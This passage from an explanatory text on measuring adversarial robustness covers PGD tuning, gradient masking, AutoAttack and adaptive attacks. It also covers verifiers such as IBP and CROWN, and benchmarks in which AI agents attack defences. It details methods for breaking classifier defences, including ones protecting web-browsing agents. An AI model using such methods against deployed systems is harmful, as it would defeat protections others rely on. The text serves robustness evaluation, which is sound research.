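If the step size α is too small, the attack may not be able to reach all of the ball. A pixel can move at most *T*α in *T* steps, and crossing the ball from one side to the other takes 2ε. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes α = 2.5ε/*T* as a conventional choice, which allows a total distance of 2.5ε for any number of steps. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that small steps can weaken PGD. In earlier work on cybersecurity classifiers, the same researchers had found PGD weaker than the one-step attack, even though it takes more steps. When they tested five step sizes with ten steps each, PGD improved with each increase and was stronger than the one-step attack at α = 0.05 and above.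 They call the effect specific to normalised tabular data, but the same limit on distance applies to images, where ten steps of 0.01 cover only a third of a radius of 0.3.

Steps that are too large make the attack jump back and forth over a peak in the loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried fixed steps from ε/100 to 2ε on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Each run took 1,000 steps and used momentum, which carries part of each move into the next. With every step size, the loss levelled off below the highest value they could reach. Their variant, which halves its step when progress stalls, reached a higher loss.

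The effect of adding steps varies widely between networks. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks within an ℓ2 ball, using five restarts for each of two step sizes. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, ten steps broke 39.9 percent of its correctly classified images, and 200 steps broke 91.6 percent. The share rose by at least 20 percentage points for 17 of the 42 networks. By contrast, the tutorial's network trained on PGD images had an error of 2.83 percent under 20 steps and 2.86 percent under 40. Training on adversarial images may flatten the loss so that fewer steps are enough, which would fit the tutorial's plots of the loss around one image.

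*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of steps and checking whether more images break. This is a sensible test for an attack that stopped too early, but it cannot detect one that is stuck, as on the contrived network above, where doubling the steps would break no more images.

Restarts help when the outcome depends on where the climb begins. The errors given earlier for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3 rose with more steps and more restarts together. Their full results separate the two:

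| Error found by PGD | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| 100 steps | 8.2% | 10.7% |

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) gives a more extreme case. Increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 57.4 to 57.2 percent. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9 percent, but used a subset of 1,000 test images, so the choice of images may explain some of the difference. The benefit of adding restarts usually shrinks well before 1,000 restarts. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, raising restarts from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

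The last choice is the loss. Cross-entropy is the usual one, but its gradient can vanish. If p_j is the probability that the network gives class j, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j$$

When the network gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_j is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change the network's predictions, but it turns a margin of 1.5 into 150. The rival class's probability is then around 10⁻⁶⁵, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. If the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so PGD doesn't move the input. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was exactly zero for almost every pixel. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work far better.

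A margin loss, which is minus the margin, avoids most of this trouble. It also avoids the mismatch that Robey and colleagues describe, in which an attack that maximises cross-entropy misses an error. Croce and Hein compared the two losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the version of PGD that most often did best, average accuracy under attack was 54.84 percent with cross-entropy and 50.42 percent with the margin loss. The margin loss isn't always better. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 40 steps found an error of 6.0 percent with a margin loss and 6.8 percent with cross-entropy. It is safer to run both attacks and count every example on which either succeeds.

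### Why researchers came to trust PGD

In 2017 it was far from obvious that climbing such an irregular loss would work. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD many times around the same image. In one experiment they plotted 20 runs per image and saw the loss rise quickly and level off at similar values. In another they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, and ran each one until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained on PGD images. The final losses for each image and network were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers.

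The runs' end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped on the straight line between them. So the loss seemed to have many separate peaks of nearly equal height, and it hardly mattered which one PGD reached. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

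This was good evidence that PGD was useful, and it helped make PGD the standard attack. But it cannot show that an image PGD fails to break is robust. Mądry and colleagues say that their experiments do not exclude isolated peaks with a much higher loss. The contrived network has such a peak, and 100,000 restarts there would produce perfectly concentrated losses. Even when the peaks are of similar height, a small difference in loss can decide whether the network's answer is wrong. In their MNIST results above, increasing the number of starts from one to 20, with 40 steps each, broke about 280 more of the 10,000 test images. The conjecture also covers only attacks that follow gradients, and some defences make gradients useless without making the network robust.

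### The cost, and when to stop early

Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to get the gradient. Attacking 10,000 images with 1,000 steps and ten restarts can therefore take up to 100 million of each. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 200 raised the computing time for Huang and colleagues' 42 networks from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

Most of this effort goes into images that PGD never breaks. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked 12 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with up to 1,000 steps per image. For every network, the median number of steps PGD needed on the images it broke was two or three. Stopping at the first success therefore easily saves computation, although Doldo and colleagues report that three popular attack libraries did not do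 so. The unbroken images still take the full 1,000 steps.

Their method also ends many of those runs early by checking whether PGD has returned to a point it already visited. Once the starting point is chosen, ordinary PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum has no randomness, and each point depends only on the one before it. If a point repeats, the run will therefore repeat the same loop forever, and the network has already classified every image in that loop correctly. Such loops are common because the step size is fixed. Suppose most pixels are stuck at the edge of the ball, but the loss is highest when one of the others is 5.5 levels above its original value. With steps of 2, that pixel may alternate between 5 and 7 levels above its original value indefinitely.

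To save memory, the method stores a hash (a short number computed from the point) instead of each point itself. Two different points could in principle have the same hash and stop a run too soon. At worst, the attack would then miss an error, and the lower bound would still be valid.

Early stopping did not change accuracy under attack for any of the 12 networks. It reduced the number of steps by about 90 percent or more for eight networks, by 42 and 46 percent for two others, and by only 1.7 percent for the remaining two, where loops rarely formed within 1,000 steps. For one large ImageNet network, the total fell from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million. Doldo and colleagues also tried using the saved steps for new random starts on seven CIFAR networks, with a limit of 500 steps per image. This lowered accuracy under attack by at most 0.34 percentage points. A run of PGD that enters a loop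 will never succeed, but the image may still have an adversarial example elsewhere in the ball.

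## How far can an attack understate the error?

An attack can miss nearly all the errors an adversary could cause. Croce and Hein ran two versions of PGD, with different loss functions, on a published CIFAR-10 network. The cross-entropy version left the network's accuracy at 89.48 percent, which gives a lower bound of 10.52 percent on adversarial test error. The other version reduced the accuracy to zero, so the adversarial test error was 100 percent, and the cross-entropy attack had understated it by almost 90 percentage points.

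Gaps this large often come from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples still exist. Designers sometimes cause it on purpose and sometimes by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three kinds (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients) and found ways around each.

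### How gradients go wrong

A shattered gradient doesn't exist or is wrong, usually because some step in the computation, such as rounding, has no useful derivative. Suppose an image has all 784 pixels at 0.52, the radius is 0.1, and a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. Suppose also that the margin is 0.12 minus twice the average increase in the rounded pixels. Brightening every pixel to 0.62 makes it round to 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the margin falls to −0.08 and the network misclassifies the image. But rounding is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. Restarts don't help either, because a random starting point almost always has a margin of about 0.08.

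Athalye and colleagues' solution, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), uses the real defence to compute the network's answer but replaces the awkward step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. For rounding, the stand-in can leave the pixels unchanged. The gradient then points towards brighter pixels, and PGD finds the error. Although the gradient is approximate, the lower bound is valid because the real defence misclassifies the final image.

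Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices every time they run. Suppose a margin starts at 0.5 and falls by eight times the average pixel change. On each run, the defence first multiplies each pixel's change independently by either 6 or −4, with equal chance. These factors average 1, so brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 lowers the margin to about −0.3, and the network is wrong on about 98 percent of runs. The gradient from a single run has the right sign for only about half the pixels, so PGD steps in nearly random directions. If the attacker averages the gradient over 100 runs, the sign is right for about 97 percent of the pixels. This averaging is called expectation over transformation.

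A randomised classifier can give different answers for the same image, so evaluators need a rule for what counts as an error. When Athalye and colleagues checked some of their attacks, they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Croce and Hein averaged accuracy over five runs.

Gradients can also vanish in a long chain of repeated computations. Some defences "purify" an image by adjusting it many times before classifying it. A toy purifier might replace each pixel value x with 3x² − 2x³ and repeat this twenty times, which turns pixels below 0.5 black and pixels above 0.5 white. Moving a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the result from black to white, but at both values the gradient is so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. An attacker can get around this by using a stand-in for the whole purifier, or by searching only among images that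 the purifier leaves unchanged. Very large scores can also make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero, as the previous section explained.

### The 2018 re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The table gives some of the results, including two on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

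| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, as claimed | Accuracy under attack, as found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as quilting | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

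Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and this shatters the gradient. In its designers' own tests, an attack with full access to the adversarially trained version left it 80 percent accurate, but adversarial images made for a different network left it only 67 percent accurate. This was a sign that the full-access attack understated the error, because an attacker who knows more about a network shouldn't do worse.

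Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial images, held up much better. Athalye and colleagues could not push either of the two defences without masked gradients below its claimed accuracy. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which had 47 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training therefore made the network less robust, probably because the network trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

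In the same month, Uesato and colleagues published an attack that doesn't need gradients. The attack, called SPSA, nudges every pixel up or down at random, runs the network, then runs it again with all the nudges reversed. The difference between the two results gives a rough slope in that direction, and averaging over many random directions gives a usable step. SPSA can handle rounding and other operations without derivatives, as long as the nudges are large enough to cross some of the jumps, but it needs a very large number of network runs. Uesato and colleagues thought the choice of gradient-free method mattered fairly little.

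### AutoAttack

These attacks took expertise and tuning, and Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation. In 2020 they released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- Croce and Hein's step-halving version of PGD, maximising cross-entropy. It starts with steps of 2ε and, after each halving, continues from the best image found so far.
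- The same algorithm with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The new loss in the second attack is the *difference of logits ratio*. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

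where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by 100, so the loss stays the same. Inflated scores can't mask its gradient as they mask that of cross-entropy.

AutoAttack pools the results of its four attacks image by image, like the pooled PGD runs in the previous section. It counts every image that at least one of the attacks breaks, so its lower bound on the error is at least as high as the best single attack's.

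The defence k-winners-take-all shows why it matters to use different kinds of attack. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the scores jump. Its designers intended this to mask the gradient and claimed 52.4 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. FAB broke none of the images that the network classified correctly, which left accuracy at 79.28 percent. The two versions of PGD left 39.99 and 32.34 percent, and Square Attack, which ignores gradients, left 20.44 percent. Together the four attacks left 18.50 percent.

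Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One MNIST network's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25 percent to zero. The only exception was a network whose designers had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of theirs. AutoAttack also gave a lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

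For ordinary adversarial training, the corrections were much smaller. Accuracy fell from 47.04 to 44.04 percent for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and from 89.62 to 88.50 percent for their MNIST network. The MNIST drop was almost entirely due to Square Attack. Both versions of PGD left accuracy at 90.57 percent, so attacks that follow gradients can miss adversarial examples even on a network not designed to mask its gradients.

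### How much does PGD miss on ordinary networks?

Comparing one attack with another can't show how many errors both of them miss. A verifier gives an independent reference, because it proves an upper bound on adversarial test error. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, used this to measure PGD on four networks trained to be provably robust. They had traced PGD's failures on ordinary networks to three causes and corrected for each of them:

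- The loss is so close to zero that its gradient becomes inaccurate. They aimed the attack at the second most likely class, which gives a larger loss.
- ReLUs and max-pooling units, which pass on only their largest input, switch when the image changes, so the gradient at the old image misleads. They replaced both with smooth stand-ins when computing the gradient, as in BPDA.
- Some networks need more steps than the attack takes. They used a rough estimate of the loss's curvature to choose a better starting point.

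| Network | Lower bound from PGD | Lower bound after corrections | Verifier's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 45.04% | 45.91% | 47.60% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 21.04% | 22.65% | 24.19% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 48.24% | 48.82% | 50.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 76.51% | 77.14% | 77.60% |

The corrections raised the lower bound by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points, and brought it within 0.46 points of the verifier's bound for the last network. For the MNIST network at ε = 0.4, the verifier's figure is the exact adversarial test error. The corrected attack still missed errors on 1.69 percent of that network's test images, so the three causes don't explain all the missed errors.

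Understating the error by a point or two is often harmless, but it becomes serious when the size of the understatement differs between the networks being compared. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a narrow CIFAR-10 network and one 16 times as wide. Under ordinary PGD, the wide network's accuracy was 10.14 points higher, but the difference shrank to 0.41 points when they corrected the attack for near-zero loss and switching units. In another test, a network trained with unusually strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had 7.11 percent accuracy under five steps of PGD, while one trained without it had 0.12 percent. With 100 steps, the first network's accuracy also fell below 0.1 percent.

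### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, so it can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find by studying how a particular defence works. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of it. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included one. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the original claim. The designers of twelve of the defences agreed that the new attacks worked.

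The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers, and relied on known techniques. Many designers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. Others maximised a loss that could be highest at an image the network classified correctly, a flaw that more steps or restarts can't fix.

The failure of all thirteen defences shows that an adaptive evaluation by a defence's own designers is weak evidence of robustness. Designers have less reason than an outsider to keep looking after their first attack fails. The result does not estimate how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated distinct ideas.

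A defence can also defeat AutoAttack with perfectly good gradients. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied defences that add a "dummy" class for every real one. Training pushes adversarial images of a frog towards "dummy frog", and the classifier then reports "dummy frog" as "frog". Suppose an attack reaches an image with scores of 2 for "frog", 6 for "dummy frog" and 3 for "truck". The score for "frog" is no longer the highest, which is what AutoAttack aims for, but the classifier still answers "frog". The appropriate margin compares the higher of the two frog scores with the best score of any other class:

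$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{j\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_j$$

Here K is the number of real classes, and y + K is the dummy for class y. In the example this margin is 6 − 3 = 3, so the attack has made little progress. Yu and colleagues built an attack that pushes down both frog scores. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of a leading defence of this kind from 58.61 percent under AutoAttack to 29.52 percent, so AutoAttack had missed an error on more than a quarter of the test images.

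Other recent re-evaluations follow a similar pattern. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that process web pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0 percent against attackers who didn't know about the defence and 8.3 percent against those who did. With added noise, it was 39.6 and 12.1 percent. The test used only 60 pages, but both drops are well outside the margin of error.

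*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) studied attackers who see only the network's scores. One earlier defence distorts those scores to mislead the attacker's search, and its designers claimed it could withstand adaptive attacks. Switching between minimising and maximising the loss whenever progress stopped cut its accuracy from 61.7 to 41.5 percent.

An attack sometimes understates the error because its own code is wrong. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, earlier evaluations of purifiers built on diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) used incorrect gradients.

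Some defences hold up against attacks adapted to them. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran several adaptive attacks on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defence lost most of its apparent robustness, a clear case of gradient masking, but two that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out an untried attack that would succeed.

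### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. AI agents that read code, run experiments and revise their plans may make automation possible.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can attack defences. It contains 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 cleaned-up versions from a self-study course. An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return a changed version of each image within a fixed radius of the original. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the changed images is less than half its original accuracy. Anyone can check this by running the defence, without assessing the agent's reasoning.

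The best agent on real code in the first version of the study used the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages to see where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Most failures came from ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Gradient masking accounted for many of the later failures. In one case, a step had no derivative, so the agent invented a gradient for it, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for an attack. When PGD failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

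In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real defences and 79 percent of the cleaned-up ones. Several agents together broke 37 and 87 percent, respectively. Agents could probably do much better by late 2026, since models have become much better at long programming tasks. Carlini and colleagues warn that some implementations were simplified or used poor settings, so breaking one doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

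Cheap automated attackers would help measure adversarial test error even if they were unreliable. The most expensive model in the first version cost a few dollars per defence, and at that price a researcher could run many agents and pool the images they break.

### Standard checks

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is struggling with masked gradients:

- A one-step attack breaks more images than an attack with many steps.
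- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Error doesn't reach 100 percent when the radius is unlimited.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A much larger radius doesn't raise the error.

Some of these signs prove that an attack has missed errors. If it breaks an image at radius 0.1 but not at 0.2, it has missed an error at 0.2. With an unlimited radius, the adversary can replace the image with any other, so the true error is 100 percent unless the classifier gives every image the same label. An attack whose measured error levels off at 80 percent as the radius grows is therefore missing errors.

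Recent papers often run several of these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) shows that accuracy keeps falling as the radius grows from 2/255 to 64/255. *MemLoss* (2025) reports 52.23 percent accuracy after 40 steps of PGD and 52.10 percent after 1,000, and treats the small difference as evidence that the attack has reached full strength. An older paper, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), compares PGD with SPSA and reports 61.1 percent accuracy under PGD and 64.9 percent under SPSA.

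Passing these checks makes the common kinds of masking less likely, but it doesn't show that the lower bound is close to the true error. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

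The contrived network from the previous section, where PGD darkens the image although the error lies in the opposite direction, passes all five checks. A one-step attack and SPSA also darken the image, and random sampling has almost no chance of finding the error. At a radius of 0.25, darkening also causes an error, so PGD's measured error rises from zero to 100 percent as the radius grows, as it should. But the network's true error is 100 percent from a radius of 0.09, while PGD's measured error stays at zero until 0.25.

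## How does a verifier give an upper bound without trying every perturbation?

A verifier computes a number that cannot be higher than the lowest margin in the perturbation set. If the number is positive, the lowest margin is also positive and the image is robust. If the number is zero or negative, the lowest margin may still be positive, so the result doesn't show whether the image is robust. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls this outcome "unknown".

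An image that the verifier fails to certify counts as an error. Let cᵢ be 1 if the verifier certifies image i and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\mathrm{AdvErr}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

If a verifier certifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images, adversarial test error is at most 10 percent. The true error may be much lower, because many of the other 1,000 images may also be robust.

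An attack such as PGD gives an upper bound on the lowest margin, because every image it tries lies in the perturbation set. A verifier gives a lower bound by replacing the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, called a relaxation, and finding the lowest margin there. Because the relaxation contains every output in the original set, its lowest margin cannot be higher than the true one. In a ten-class problem, the verifier does this for each of the nine wrong classes and certifies the image if all nine results are positive.

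### Interval bound propagation

The simplest relaxation is a range for every unit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each range as a centre μ and a radius r. For the pixels, μ is the original image and r is ε, apart from pixels that would leave the valid range. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

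$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The second formula holds because moving input k by up to r_k moves output i by up to |W_ik| r_k, and in the worst case all these effects add up. For the ReLU it is easier to use the two ends of the range, l = μ − r and u = μ + r. Since max(0, t) never falls as t rises, the new ends are max(0, l) and max(0, u). The verifier repeats these two steps up to the last layer. Interval bound propagation (IBP) therefore costs about as much as running the network twice.

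A network with two pixels is enough to see where IBP goes wrong. Let s₁ and s₂ be the changes to the pixels divided by ε, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Two ReLUs receive the inputs

$$a = s_1 + \tfrac12 s_2 + 0.3, \qquad b = s_1$$

and the margin is

$$m = 0.7 + \max(0,a) - \max(0,b)$$

The unchanged image has a margin of 1.0. The lowest margin is 0.5, which the adversary reaches with s₂ = −1 and any s₁ of at least 0.2, so the image is robust.

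Under IBP, the range of a is 0.3 ± 1.5 and the range of b is 0 ± 1. After the ReLUs the ranges are 0 to 1.8 and 0 to 1, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.7 + 0 − 1 = −0.3, and IBP does not certify the image. This bound combines an output of 0 from the first ReLU with an output of 1 from the second. But the second ReLU outputs 1 only when s₁ = 1, and then the first outputs at least 0.8. IBP allows this combination, which cannot occur, because it bounds each unit separately.

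The loss compounds with depth. For two consecutive linear layers, the true radius of the output is |W₂W₁|r, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. The two differ whenever an input affects an output through several units and the effects partly cancel. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees and adds constants large enough to keep all ReLUs on. The first rotation turns a square onto its corner, and IBP encloses it in an upright square √2 times as wide. After two layers, the original square is upright again at its original size, but IBP's square is twice as wide. After 20 layers, IBP's square is 1,024 times as wide.

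Gowal and colleagues avoid one instance of this by computing a range for the difference between the correct class's score and its rival's, rather than a separate range for each score. They first subtract one class's row of the final weights from the other's, so a hidden unit that raises both scores equally cancels out.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation keeps the linear layers exact and replaces only the ReLUs. Suppose the input h of a ReLU lies between l and u. Only an unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, needs relaxing, because its graph has a bend at zero. The smallest convex set that contains this graph is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it, where z is the output:

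$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge h, \qquad z \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(h-l)$$

The third inequality keeps the ReLU's output on or below the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. When these inequalities replace every unstable ReLU, finding the lowest margin becomes a linear program.

In the example, the third inequality allows the second ReLU to output up to ½b + ½. The linear program reaches its minimum at s₁ = 0.2 and s₂ = −1, where the first ReLU outputs 0. The second ReLU's actual output there is 0.2, but the triangle allows 0.6, which gives a margin of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. This margin is still well below the true minimum of 0.5, but it is positive, so the triangle relaxation certifies the image.

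The triangle has area ½|l|u, so the tightness of the final bound depends on how tight l and u are. In the first hidden layer, IBP's ranges are exact. For deeper layers, a verifier can treat each unit's input as the network's output and bound it with the same method, one layer after another. A loose range in an early layer makes the triangles there bigger, which makes the ranges in later layers looser.

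### CROWN and α-CROWN

Solving a large linear program for every image and every rival class is slow. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, needs no solver. It places each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha h \;\le\; \max(0,h) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(h-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

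The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where an output has a positive weight, CROWN substitutes the lower line, and where it has a negative weight, the upper line. The result is a lower bound that is linear in the inputs of those ReLUs, and therefore also in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the substitution leads back to the pixels and leaves m ≥ v·x + c for every x in the perturbation set. The lowest value of such an expression over an ℓ∞ ball around x₀ is

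$$v \cdot x_0 + c - \varepsilon \sum_k |v_k|$$

For the two-pixel network, the substitution gives

$$m \;\ge\; 0.7 + \alpha\big(s_1 + \tfrac12 s_2 + 0.3\big) - \big(\tfrac12 s_1 + \tfrac12\big) = 0.2 + 0.3\alpha + \big(\alpha - \tfrac12\big)s_1 + \tfrac12\alpha\, s_2$$

The pixel change s₁ reaches the margin through both ReLUs, and here its two effects partly cancel *before* CROWN takes the worst case. IBP takes the worst case at every layer and so loses the cancellation. The lowest value of the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.2α − |α − ½|, which depends heavily on the slope:

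| Lower slope α | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the margin | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.5 |

Zhang and colleagues choose a slope of 1 if u is at least |l| and a slope of 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example u is 1.8 and |l| is 1.2, so the slope is 1 and the bound is −0.5, which is worse than IBP's. A small area for each unit does not guarantee a good bound for the network. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that every slope from 0 to 1 gives a "tightest" line, meaning that no other valid line is at least as high everywhere. It also reports that tighter lines sometimes lead to looser final bounds.

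Zhang and colleagues compared the rule on larger networks with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. The average certified ℓ∞ radius rose 21 percent, from 0.0082 to 0.0100, on a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, and 26 percent, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. These radii are still tiny. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is more than 18 times as large as 0.00169. Each certificate also covered only one randomly chosen wrong class. For a network with over 10,000 units, a certificate took about a minute on one processor core.

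Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as variables to optimise, a method now known as α-CROWN. Starting from slopes set by a simple rule, they raise the bound by projected gradient descent, applied to the slopes instead of the pixels. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so stopping at a poor point only makes the bound looser, whereas in an attack it means missing an error. In the example, the best slope is 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.1, the same as the linear program.

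With l and u fixed, optimal slopes give exactly the linear program's bound. But α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program that takes its l and u from a fast method, because the slopes in early layers also affect the ranges of later units, and optimising them shrinks the triangles. A linear program cannot optimise l and u in this way, because it would no longer be linear if they were variables. Xu and colleagues report that their procedure is also ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program, because it runs on graphics processors.

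The verifier α,β-CROWN still relies on this idea. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it certifies a region using the minimum of a linear lower bound, and splits the region into smaller ones if the result is inconclusive.

### Dual and semidefinite bounds

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) obtains nearly the same bounds by a different method. Every linear program that minimises one quantity has a dual, a second linear program that maximises another. Any feasible solution of the dual, optimal or not, has a value no higher than the minimum of the original program. One can therefore guess a feasible dual solution and get a valid lower bound on the margin without solving either program.

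Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of the triangle relaxation has the form of a neural network almost identical to the one that computes gradients, so one backward pass gives the bound. The only free choice is one number between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU, which they set to u/(u − l). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) later proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that these numbers are the lower slopes of CROWN. With Wong and Kolter's setting the bound equals Fast-Lin's, and with Zhang and colleagues' rule it equals CROWN's. In the two-pixel example, u/(u − l) is 1.8/3 = 0.6, which gives a bound of −0.02 and narrowly fails to certify the image.

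The semidefinite bound of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, is a different relaxation. It starts by writing a ReLU exactly, with a quadratic equation:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge h, \qquad z\,(z-h) = 0$$

The last condition says that z equals either 0 or h. The method then collects the number 1, all pixels and all unit outputs in one vector v and forms the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries. All the conditions are linear in P, except that P must be the product of a single vector with itself. The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that P be positive semidefinite, which means that P could be a table of *average* products over some random choice of v. Minimising the margin over the matrices that meet these conditions is a semidefinite program, a convex problem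 that standard methods can solve.

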